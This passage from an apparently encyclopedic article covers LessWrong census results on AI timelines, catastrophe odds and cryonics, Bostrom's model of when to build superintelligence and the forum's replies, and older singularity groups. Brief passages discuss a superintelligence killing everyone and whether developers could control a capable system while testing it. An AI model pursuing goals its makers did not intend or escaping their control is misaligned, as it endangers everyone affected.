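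The researchers are not neutral either. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book arguing that people should abolish death, and Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which stores preserved patients. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave it better odds, perhaps because the evidence persuaded them or because people who like the idea read more about it. Most physicians have no special knowledge of how the brain stores memories, so 25.5% is best read as a sign that doctors don't consider the idea absurd.

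They were more definite about how to treat patients who want it. About 71% would allow a doctor to give a dying patient an anticlotting drug solely to improve the preservation, and 12% would not. For patients who had chosen an assisted death, 44% thought it should be legal to begin preservation once the patient was unconscious but before their heart stopped, and 29% disagreed. As far as the researchers know, no country allows this.

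## What do members believe and do, according to surveys?

LessWrong members have surveyed one another since 2009 about when they expect the Singularity, how likely they think a global catastrophe is, and whether they have signed up for cryonics. They call this survey the census. Most respondents are at least considering cryonics, but only about one in twenty has signed up.

### How the census works

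Scott Alexander ran the census until 2014. A member who writes as Screwtape later revived it and now usually posts it as an online form in December. Screwtape doesn't work for the forum and publishes a draft about a month early so that members can suggest changes. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) included 15 questions on probabilities. Respondents can skip any question, and by tradition those who comment that they have finished receive upvotes.

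The latest census closed in January 2026. Screwtape planned to publish an analysis later that month, according to *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), but *Surveys*, LessWrong's list of survey posts, still had no results in June 2026. The most recent answers therefore come from the 2024 census.

The number of survey respondents has varied widely. *2022 Survey Results* lists 166 in 2009, 3,083 in 2016 and 61 in 2020. There were 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. LessWrong had more than two million users in 2024, so fewer than one in 7,000 took part that year.

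Those few respondents were also self-selected. In 2023, mentions on two podcasts brought in about as many answers as a banner on LessWrong's front page. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which Screwtape thought couldn't possibly be true of users in general. In the same survey, 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. The census therefore describes the people most attached to the forum better than it describes ordinary readers.

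### Who answers

The median respondent in 2024 was 31, and about half lived in the United States. About 92% were male at birth, 78% were non-Hispanic white, and 83% had no children. About 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. The most common political labels were liberal (36%) and libertarian (28%).

About 78% of respondents were atheists, although 63% had grown up in families that believed in a god. The median estimate of the probability that God exists was 1%. The median reported IQ was 135, but only 66 people gave a score, and people with high scores may have been more willing to report them.

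### What they expect from AI

The table gives the median answers, with the range covering the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the Singularity | 2040 (2033–2060) | 2040 (2032–2060) |
| Year AI can do the intellectual work of human experts | 2030 (2026–2035) | Not asked |
| A catastrophe kills over 90% of humanity by 2100 | 35% (20–70%), after reversing the answers | 30% (10–65%) |
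| An average person frozen today is revived | 10% (3–30%) | 10% (3–30%) |
| Someone now alive reaches the age of 1,000 | 20% (3–60%) | 25% (4–70%) |

Respondents expected the Singularity much sooner in 2022 than in 2016. At least half of the 2022 respondents gave an earlier year than three-quarters of the 2016 respondents did. The obvious explanation is that large language models arrived in between, but far fewer people answered in 2022, and they may have been a different sort of member. Screwtape was puzzled that the answers hadn't also drawn closer together, since people should agree more about a date as it approaches.

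In the 2023 answers, the median date for expert-level AI was ten years before the median for the Singularity, which looks like a slow takeoff. In a separate poll of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, the medians were 2035 for human-level AI and about 2038 for the Singularity. But the census didn't define the Singularity, so some respondents may have meant a superintelligence and others a transformed world. The question about expert work was also vague, and 31 of the 425 people who answered it gave 2023 or an earlier year. The gap between two medians is weak evidence of how long any one member expects a takeoff to last.

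In 2023, respondents' median probability that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024 was 60%, but it came out in August 2025. One miss is weak evidence about the accuracy of their longer-term forecasts. All of these answers also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic and the shorter forecasts that followed it.

The 2023 respondents were fairly happy with how much of the forum was about AI. When Screwtape asked whether the heavy emphasis on alignment had been good for the world, the median answer was 7 out of 10. AI content was a common answer to both the question about the best thing on LessWrong and the one about the worst.

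### Do most members expect a catastrophe?

In the 2023 survey, the question under the heading "Global catastrophic risk" was about the chance that humanity reaches 2100 *without* a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median answer was 65%. Anyone who followed the wording and gave that answer thought humanity would probably avoid such a catastrophe, although the heading makes the figure look like a 65% chance of one.

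Screwtape noticed the problem and reversed the question for 2024. The median that year was 30%, close to the 35% you get by subtracting the 2023 figure from 100%. Some people in 2023 probably answered the heading instead of the question, so the 2024 figure is more reliable.

Most respondents think such a catastrophe is less likely than not, but they still consider the danger very high. A quarter of all respondents put the probability above 65%. The question covers every cause, including nuclear war and disease, so the answers don't show how much of the danger respondents attribute to AI.

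### Living to a thousand

The last question in the table has the label "Anti-Agathics", a science-fiction term for drugs that stop ageing. Respondents estimated the chance that at least one person alive today will live to be a thousand, and their own chances of doing so could be much lower.

The question also involves more than medicine. One member pointed out that nobody can live for a thousand years if a catastrophe kills everyone first, while a friendly superintelligence could make such lifespans easy. A high answer may therefore reflect optimism about AI more than any view about research on ageing. Another member wondered whether a person who had moved into a computer or a robot body would count. Screwtape prefers to keep the old wording so that people can compare answers across years.

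Respondents to the cryonics question have to assume that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation before revival becomes possible. The question also concerns an average patient frozen today, whereas most respondents are young and would be frozen decades from now, perhaps by better methods.

Answers to this question have hardly changed. Across the censuses from 2009 to 2014, the median was 10% and the mean 21%. In 2024 the median was again 10% and the mean 22%, even though preservation methods had improved since.

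### Who has signed up

| Are you signed up for cryonics? | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, or finishing the paperwork | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| No, would like to but haven't got round to it | 21.5% | 19.5% |
| No, would like to but unavailable in my area | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| No, still considering it | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| No, and don't want to | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| Never thought about it, or don't understand it | 3.6% | 3.8% |

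In the 2024 census, only 13 respondents (5%) had signed up for cryonics, while about twelve times as many wanted it or were considering it. Even if the sample had been random, the true share who had signed up could easily be between 3% and 8%. The share is probably lower among ordinary readers, because the census attracts committed members.

That 5% is still very high compared with the rate outside the community. Alcor had 1,062 members worldwide when the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote *LessWrong and cryonics*, a reanalysis of the early censuses.

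The cryonics sign-up rate is low, however, by the kind of calculation that members recommend. Suppose someone gives the median answers. Their 10% chance of revival falls to 7% after allowing for a 30% chance of catastrophe, and to about 4% if a team has a 60% chance of reaching them in time. If a revival is worth $2.5 million, as Hanson's figures imply, that 4% chance is worth about $2,100 a year over fifty years. A young member of Tomorrow.bio pays about half that, so the calculation favours signing up unless the person values a second life at less than about half of Hanson's figure or would rather spend the money on something else.

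### Why did the more sceptical members sign up?

In the 2012 census and again in 2013, Alexander was puzzled to find that experienced members were more likely than newcomers to have signed up for cryonics, even though they thought it less likely to work. He compared 93 newcomers, who had been around for less than six months and had no karma, with 134 experienced members, who had more than two years on the forum and over 1,000 karma. Newcomers gave cryonics a 21% chance of working on average, and experienced members gave it 15%. None of the newcomers had signed up, but 13% of the experienced members had. 48% of newcomers rejected the idea outright, compared with 25% of experienced members.

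The difference in the odds wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. But the 2012 averages, 15% and 12%, differed in the same direction.

Alexander suggested that experienced members were better at taking ideas seriously. He imagined a badly designed lottery that sells only ten $1 tickets for a $1 million jackpot. One man works out that a ticket is worth about $100,000 on average but doesn't buy any, because he assumes that lotteries are for fools. Another does the same sum and buys all ten. Alexander thought newcomers treated cryonics as the first man treated the lottery. Experienced members thought cryonics was less likely to work than newcomers did, but some of them decided that even a small chance of a much longer life was worth paying for.

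Mitchell Porter, another member, objected that the averages might be mixing two kinds of people. In a breakdown of the 2013 data he cited, experienced members who had signed up gave cryonics a 26% chance on average, and those who had not signed up gave it 12%. If 13% of a group say 26% and the other 87% say 12%, the group's average is about 14%. So the experienced members could be more sceptical on average and include more people who had signed up, even if the sceptics were not the ones signing up.

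Experienced members in the same breakdown disagreed widely about cryonics. The median chance they gave it was 1% among the 32 who didn't want it, 5% among the 44 who were still considering it, and 25% among those who wanted it but hadn't signed up.

Porter's objection removes the apparent paradox, but it doesn't explain why no newcomers had signed up, even though some of them also thought cryonics had a good chance of working. One reader took their inaction to be Alexander's real point. But there are ordinary explanations that don't require long-time members to reason better. The newcomers had been on the forum for an average of 1.3 months, which is hardly enough time to read about cryonics, choose a provider and arrange life insurance. They were probably younger and had less money. People who liked cryonics may also have been more likely to stay on a forum that promoted it, and those who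 stayed made friends who had signed up. According to a later comment on the post, Alexander no longer endorses the post.

In *LessWrong and cryonics*, Branwen tried to settle the question with more data. He combined five censuses from 2009 to 2014, removing people who said they had answered an earlier one. This left 3,920 responses, of which 64% included a karma score, a probability for cryonics and a sign-up status. He then calculated how closely each pair went together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

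- probability and closeness to signing up: 0.27
- karma and closeness to signing up: 0.06
- karma and probability: −0.04

In line with Alexander's pattern, members with more karma were slightly closer to signing up for cryonics and slightly more pessimistic about it. But both relationships are so weak that a member's karma is almost useless for predicting either. Branwen thought this was partly because karma is so uneven. Half of the people who reported a score had zero or less, while one had 15,000.

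When Branwen adjusted for this and plotted the answers, low-karma members' estimates varied widely, while high-karma members' estimates clustered at roughly 10%. This counts against the idea that experienced members sign up simply because they are overconfident about cryonics. Branwen could not tell from the graph whether the more optimistic high-karma members were also the ones signing up. He wrote code to test whether experience makes people sign up in some way other than by changing their estimate of the odds, but left the analysis unfinished and reported no result.

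### Belief in cryonics is a poor guide to signing up

Later data make the odds look even less important. In 2023, the median estimates by level of interest were:

- signed up: 17.5%
- would like to but haven't got round to it: 30%
- still considering it: 10%
- don't want to: 5%

People who rejected cryonics gave it the lowest odds of working, but those who kept putting off signing up gave it higher odds than those who had signed up. In one earlier census, the 36 people who had signed up gave an average chance of 21%, compared with 22% for all respondents. More than a third of the 36 put the chance below 10%.

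A stronger belief that cryonics works isn't the main difference between people who sign up and people who only want to. Age may be a factor, since older members have more money and more reason to hurry. The two groups may also differ in whether they would want to wake up in the future at all, as some people fear it would be a terrible place, but the census has no question about that.

### How much are the numbers worth?

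The reliability of these answers depends on how well respondents can put numbers on their beliefs, which some census questions test. In 2023 respondents guessed the weight of *Opportunity*, a Mars rover, and estimated the chance that they were within 10% of the truth. On average they gave themselves a 22% chance, but only about 12% were right. In 2024 respondents guessed the number of railway stations in Tokyo. Their average confidence was 20%, but nobody came within 10%. Nearly everyone can get a single odd question wrong, so this doesn't prove that members are overconfident in general.

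Screwtape also scored the 80 people who had answered every suitable forecasting question in 2023. The score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The average was 0.213, and it was practically the same, 0.212, among those who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

Respondents did less well on a 2024 test of how consistently they value things. Screwtape scattered four questions through the survey that together gave two prices for LessWrong. One was what respondents would pay for it directly, and the other came from comparing LessWrong with chatbots, chatbots with IQ points, and IQ points with money. For the typical respondent, the two prices differed by a factor of about 33. The wording and the difficulty of the comparisons explain some of this gap, but anyone deciding on cryonics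 by expected value has to price things much less familiar than LessWrong.

Surveys about cryonics alone can also be skewed by who chooses to answer questions on the topic. *ACX 2021 survey* covers readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog Alexander started after Slate Star Codex. Its organiser warns that the results reflect both who reads the blog and who chose to respond. The organiser also supports cryonics and admits that this affected the survey and its analysis.

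Signing up for cryonics is also the only step towards a longer life that respondents could report in 2023 or 2024, so the results don't show how many members take drugs in the hope of slowing ageing, give money to research on it or work in the field. *Why rationalists are not much concerned about mortality* (2022), a post on the forum, suggests that the numbers are small. It gives one person's impression that most rationalists they know think dying is bad, but that few do what they can about it and almost nobody works on the problem. That impression fits the gap between how many members want cryonics and how many have arranged it.

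Respondents can enter a code that lets Screwtape match some people's answers across years. The matched answers could show whether time on the forum makes people more likely to sign up, or whether people who would have signed up anyway are more likely to stay.

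## Does the hope of long life argue for building superintelligence sooner?

If a friendly superintelligence could end ageing, people it could have saved die during each year of delay. But if people rush to build one and get its goals wrong, it could kill everyone. Members who agree that death is bad therefore disagree about how fast to build AI, and Yudkowsky has argued both for hurrying and for stopping.

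### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In "Staring into the Singularity", which he began at seventeen, Yudkowsky wrote that he was fed up with a planet where 150,000 people died every day. He wanted the Singularity as soon as possible because a superintelligence could end death, disease and hunger. In his 1999 plan, he also wanted to hurry so that the Singularity would arrive before anyone could destroy the world with nanotechnology.

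Yudkowsky also argued that building superintelligence quickly was safe. He reasoned that if some things are truly good, a superintelligence will be clever enough to discover them and will act accordingly, and if nothing is truly good, a world where AI has killed everyone is no worse than this one. Both parts of the argument fail. An AI could understand what is good without caring about it, as Yudkowsky himself later argued, and people would still rather live even if nothing is truly good.

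In a series of essays in September 2008, Yudkowsky described how he gave up this argument. Around 2000 he had started to design a fallback in case an AI found no true morality to follow, which led him to treat an AI's goals as something its makers had to get right. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from 30 September, he considered what would have happened if he had succeeded in building the AI he first wanted. He had believed this was the best course, but he now saw that Nature "was still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you". He concluded that he should have refused to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

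Yudkowsky describes his younger self as an accelerationist in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares. He still wants an end to ageing, but no longer thinks that rushing to build AI would bring it about.

### If future generations count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how much humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If people ran as simulations on enormous computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

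Despite this apparently overwhelming case for speed, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose humanity could use the stars for one billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years.

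Even so, waiting forever would be a mistake if other disasters could destroy civilisation first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed those disasters against the danger from AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who valued only their own survival would accept a higher risk.

### If only people now alive count

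A *person-affecting* view judges actions by their effects on particular people and gives no weight to the happy lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom also considered this view in 2003. If people now alive can expect only ordinary lifespans, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if they might live for thousands of years, it matters a great deal whether they survive until the technology that makes this possible arrives. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction.

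Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 50% risk of killing everyone and that 1% of people die each year from other causes. If people build it now, each person has a 50% chance of reaching a safe superintelligence. If they wait a year, each person has a 99% chance of still being alive, so waiting improves their odds only if the chance that the AI is safe rises above 0.50/0.99, or about 50.5%. The year's delay must therefore cut the risk by more than about half a percentage point.

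The table shows how large the cut must be, in percentage points, for other risks and death rates.

| Chance of dying within the year | 10% AI risk | 50% AI risk | 90% AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 5% (someone of about 80) | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.53 |

An 80-year-old needs about 75 times as much safety progress as a 20-year-old to make the same delay worthwhile. Less progress is needed when the AI is more dangerous, because people who die waiting lose a smaller chance of a long life.

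Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can do the same calculation using the chance that something other than superintelligence destroys civilisation. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a one-year delay is worthwhile once it cuts a 50% risk from superintelligence by about 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction the average person needed.

The sum gives no value to the ordinary years people would enjoy while waiting, or to anyone not yet born. It also leaves out the chance that medicine extends lives without superintelligence, and outcomes worse than death. And it compares building now only with building next year, although safety research may take several years to produce results.

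### Bostrom's risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the person-affecting case in much more detail. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

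In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

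Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The next table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy. The columns show the risk of building superintelligence today, and the rows show what share of the remaining risk researchers remove each year.

| Risk removed each year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
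| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14 years instead of 31 in the last column. A LessWrong reader who repeated the calculation found the mistake.)

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research leaves little to gain by waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk is about 19%, and another year of research would remove less than two percentage points, too little to make up for the people who would die in that year.

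The best time to build can change sharply with the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its current level each year, the best choice in the basic model is to build immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life with superintelligence is also twice as good, building immediately is best again. Adding some reluctance to gamble with one's life makes the best delay 4.4 years.

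The basic model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.8% in his formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eight months is therefore too short, though 11 years is too long because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

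In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the first highly capable system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. He expects the biggest gains in the first weeks or months. He therefore suggests that developers build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if developers can control the system while they test it, and Yudkowsky doubts they can.

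People also have different interests in the timing. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as Bostrom thinks policy might, usually favours building sooner.

He doesn't recommend a policy, partly because a pause could go badly. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or might never lift it. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, though some of them are ways a pause could fail to stop AI development, not effects of stopping it.

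### The argument on LessWrong

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong in February 2026, and many of the replies were hostile. Habryka compared the paper's moral view to that of somebody who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it, an attitude he called "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

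Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, not claiming that it was the whole truth. He thought governments came closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity ends. That seems fair, since a person can put their own children first and still be appalled at the thought of there being no more children.

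One reader calculated how much longer people would delay superintelligence if they cared even modestly about future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model gives a best delay of eight months and a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008 years. The delay rose to at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's table.

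The same reader imagined a deal in which 97% of people die for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Yet almost anyone would find the deal horrifying, even though the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what raises average life expectancy, not what is acceptable.

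Other readers argued that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled a superintelligence, they could hold everyone else in permanent servitude, or keep the longevity treatments for themselves. Bostrom's calculations leave out permanent servitude and assume that everyone gets the treatments.

Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but people who build a superintelligence take the risk for everyone. Häggström thinks they should first get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, Bostrom's life expectancy figures don't reflect what people want.

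Bostrom also had some support. One commenter wrote that if 10^23 future people count equally, the billions alive today barely matter, and that a pause would seriously harm people alive today by delaying medical progress. The commenter admitted that the case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low. Some accelerationist groups outside the forum go further and treat speed as a goal in itself.

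### Ways to wait

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, though they also hope for the longer lives and other benefits it might bring. Yudkowsky calls the choice between building it now and never having those benefits a "false dichotomy". They think building it now would kill the people it is supposed to save.

Bostrom's own model largely supports their view if it starts from their estimate of the danger. With a 99% risk today, the best delay is about 16 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, or 36 years if it falls by a hundredth. If the risk doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to build superintelligence. So people who care only about their own survival could support a ban if they thought AI was dangerous enough. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the risk and how fast research can reduce it, rather than about how bad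 death is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest making some people more intelligent through genetic engineering, so that they can work out how to build AI safely. Other members add that smarter researchers could find treatments for ageing. But genetically engineered children would need at least 20 years to grow up and learn the field. At today's death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in 25 years.

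Whether that wait is worthwhile depends mainly on how dangerous AI is now. Suppose 1% of people die each year, so 78% of those alive today survive for 25 years. If the risk today is 50%, it has to fall below 36% for the wait to improve their chances of reaching a safe superintelligence. If the risk today is 95%, it only has to fall below 94%. Provided that a ban could last that long, enhancement is therefore a very good plan for a pessimist, but an optimist needs a much larger fall in risk to justify the deaths during the wait.

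Brain emulation is another possible route. *Superintelligence 27*, from the forum's reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, gives pessimism about controlling AI as a reason to promote emulation. Emulated researchers would start with human values, but humanity might still face a second transition, to AI, soon afterwards.

Cryonics would give people who die during a pause another chance. One commenter noted that Bostrom's argument applies equally to cryonics, and that a failed preservation does not kill anyone else. If everyone who died had a 25% chance of revival by a safe superintelligence, a one-year delay in the first illustration would need to cut the risk by 0.38 points instead of 0.51.

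In the LessWrong thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait for AI, and that progress in treating ageing would be even better. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods work, but considered the social obstacles formidable. Cost is another obstacle, since preserving the brains of everyone who dies would cost about $2.8 trillion a year at Sparks's current price of $45,000, though it would presumably be much cheaper at that scale. For now, cryonics can make waiting safer only for the few people who have arranged it.

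### Should someone who expects a catastrophe sign up or save?

A passage in the forum post *How much should we value life?* praises Yudkowsky for seeing at once that the idea of a Singularity had to affect all his other beliefs. By that standard, members who expect superintelligence within a few years should also reconsider their plans for old age.

Cryonics becomes less useful to a young person whether AI goes well or badly. If AI kills everyone, nobody will revive the patients, and if it goes well, people who are still alive won't need reviving. Cryonics helps only those who die before the arrival of a superintelligence able and willing to bring them back.

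Suppose a healthy 30-year-old has a 0.1% chance of dying each year and expects superintelligence in five years, with a 50% risk of catastrophe. The chance that they die before it arrives and that it then goes well is about 0.25%. If there is a 60% chance that a cryonics team arrives in time and a 25% chance that the brain keeps enough information, the chance of revival is about one in 2,700. At Hanson's value of $2.5 million for a revival, that chance is worth about $900, while five years of Tomorrow.bio's service costs more than $5,000.

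For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year, the same assumptions give a 1.7% chance of revival, worth about $42,000. Tomorrow.bio's brain-only service would cost less than $25,000 on average, because most of the price is due only if the person dies. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for cryonics much more for the young than for the old. A young person who isn't sure when superintelligence will arrive can still take out cheap insurance and cancel it later.

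Saving for retirement is less clear-cut. A 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years halves the expected value of retirement savings, which is like losing about 7% a year. Most safe investments don't earn enough to make up for that, though an employer's dollar-for-dollar match would. If AI goes well, it might make everyone so rich that savings hardly matter, but it might also take most jobs and leave people dependent on what they own, which would make savings matter more.

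Saving unnecessarily is also a smaller mistake than spending everything. A member who saves and then dies in a catastrophe has given up some holidays, but one who spends everything and is wrong about AI could be poor for decades.

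## How does LessWrong differ from other singularity communities?

Some groups that expect a Singularity are older than LessWrong, and some are larger. Most other Singularity groups share its hope that technology will end ageing, but few worry as much that AI will kill everyone first. The groups also don't all mean the same thing by "Singularity".

### Three meanings of one word

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a much bolder claim.

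He called the first school "accelerating change", and its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology helps people make more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

The "event horizon" school follows Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who coined the term. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you played as well as it does.

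Yudkowsky placed himself with I. J. Good in the "intelligence explosion" school. Its core claim is that smarter minds can design still smarter ones, and its strong claim is that this process accelerates rapidly to superintelligence, which the community calls "foom".

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending that trend to 2099 means making a forecast about a world full of superhuman minds, and Vinge's strong claim rules out such forecasts. It also assumes that chips will keep improving at the pace of human engineers. If AI engineers thought a thousand times as fast and nothing else held them up, they would do two years' work in about 18 hours, and chips would improve much faster. Kurzweil does let his doubling times shrink, but only gradually.

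Yudkowsky doesn't accept Vinge's strong claim either. He thinks people can predict something about the outcome of a superintelligence pursuing a given goal, even if they can't predict its moves, as in his example of playing Kasparov. He found it very annoying when people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

The schools overlap more than his list suggests. Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity quotes Good's argument and mentions human extinction as a possible result. Vinge thought people couldn't predict what would happen after superhuman intelligence arrived, but could guess when it would arrive. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

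### The Extropians

The Extropians, on whose mailing list Yudkowsky first argued about these ideas, had a creed and a social life. The philosopher Max More wrote the creed and kept revising it. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the list to criticise a draft that increased the number of principles from five to seven. The final seven were perpetual progress, practical optimism, rational thinking, self-transformation, self-direction, intelligent use of technology and support for an open society.

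In The Rational Argumentator's copy of the later *Principles of Extropy*, perpetual progress includes "an open-ended lifespan" and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits. The principles set out attitudes and give no timetable. The group's old FAQ defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky complained that this was only a definition, because nothing followed from it.

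The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" Some members, including More (born Max O'Connor), took new names as a first step towards transforming themselves. Their vocabulary included "cryocrastination", which means putting off signing up for cryonics. After the group ended, the habit continued on LessWrong, where about a fifth of respondents to the 2024 census wanted cryonics but hadn't got round to signing up.

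Max More's Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and he ran the cryonics organization Alcor for most of the 2010s. The institute's members had discussed the dangers of new technology, but their principle of practical optimism meant acting on positive expectations. Yudkowsky kept the Extropians' hopes for the future but abandoned that optimism.

### Kurzweil and Singularity University

Kurzweil has probably introduced more people to the idea of the Singularity than anyone else. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, when people would have merged with machines and become vastly more intelligent.

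His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second a given amount of money could buy. It runs from mechanical calculators around 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Each technology reached its limits, but another took over and the curve kept rising. In a 2001 essay he estimated that the 21st century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade, the first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

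Kurzweil hopes to live long enough to benefit. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, at least for people who look after themselves carefully. From then on, medicine would add at least a year to the time they have left every year. Someone with 20 years left would live another 30 if medicine added four months every year, because they would use up only eight months of their remaining time each year. If it added eleven months a year, they would live another 240 years. At twelve months, their time would never run out, though accidents could still kill them.

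Kurzweil has said that people already get back about four months of life expectancy for each year they live. That looks too high, since life expectancy in the United States hardly rose between 2010 and 2019. As a precaution, Kurzweil takes many supplements and has signed up with Alcor.

Ray Kurzweil has written at length about the dangers of new technology, including AI. But he expects people to add AI to their own brains, so he doesn't see humans and machines as opposing sides. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because he thought its terms were too vague.

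In 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, set up Singularity University at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley. It doesn't award degrees. It taught a summer course in which students planned projects that could help a billion people within ten years, and it sells shorter courses to executives. Its teachers present AI as one of several fast-improving technologies, along with robotics and biotechnology, that people can use to solve the world's problems, and a student could take a course there without considering whether the Singularity might be deadly.

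### Humanity+ and the longevity forums

Humanity+ is the main international association of transhumanists. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, and it publishes books and holds conferences. Its members support longer lives and enhanced minds and bodies, whether or not a Singularity brings these about. Its official declaration is more cautious than the Extropian principles. It warns that the misuse of new technologies could cause humanity to lose most or all of what it values, and calls for research into reducing such risks. Bostrom later became one of the best-known writers on these risks.

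Longecity, an online forum that began in 2002 as the Immortality Institute, has the narrower aim of ending involuntary death. Its members compare supplements, report what happened when they took them and raise money for small laboratory studies. LessWrong's members mostly leave this practical work to others. On Longecity, AI comes up chiefly as a tool that might speed up medical research, and people who join to discuss their blood tests have little reason to learn about alignment.

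### Goertzel and the cosmists

Ben Goertzel, whose technical objections to a sudden takeoff appeared earlier, revived the name of a pre-revolutionary Russian movement in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). One of the movement's founders, the librarian Nikolai Fedorov, taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all its ancestors by scientific means.

Goertzel and the Italian futurist Giulio Prisco listed ten convictions for modern cosmism. Cosmists expect people to merge with technology, upload their minds and spread to the stars. They hope engineers will eventually learn to manipulate space and time and resurrect the dead by copying them into the future. Cryonicists need part of a patient's brain to survive, whereas cosmists hope to recover even people who left nothing behind. Nobody knows of any physics that would allow this.

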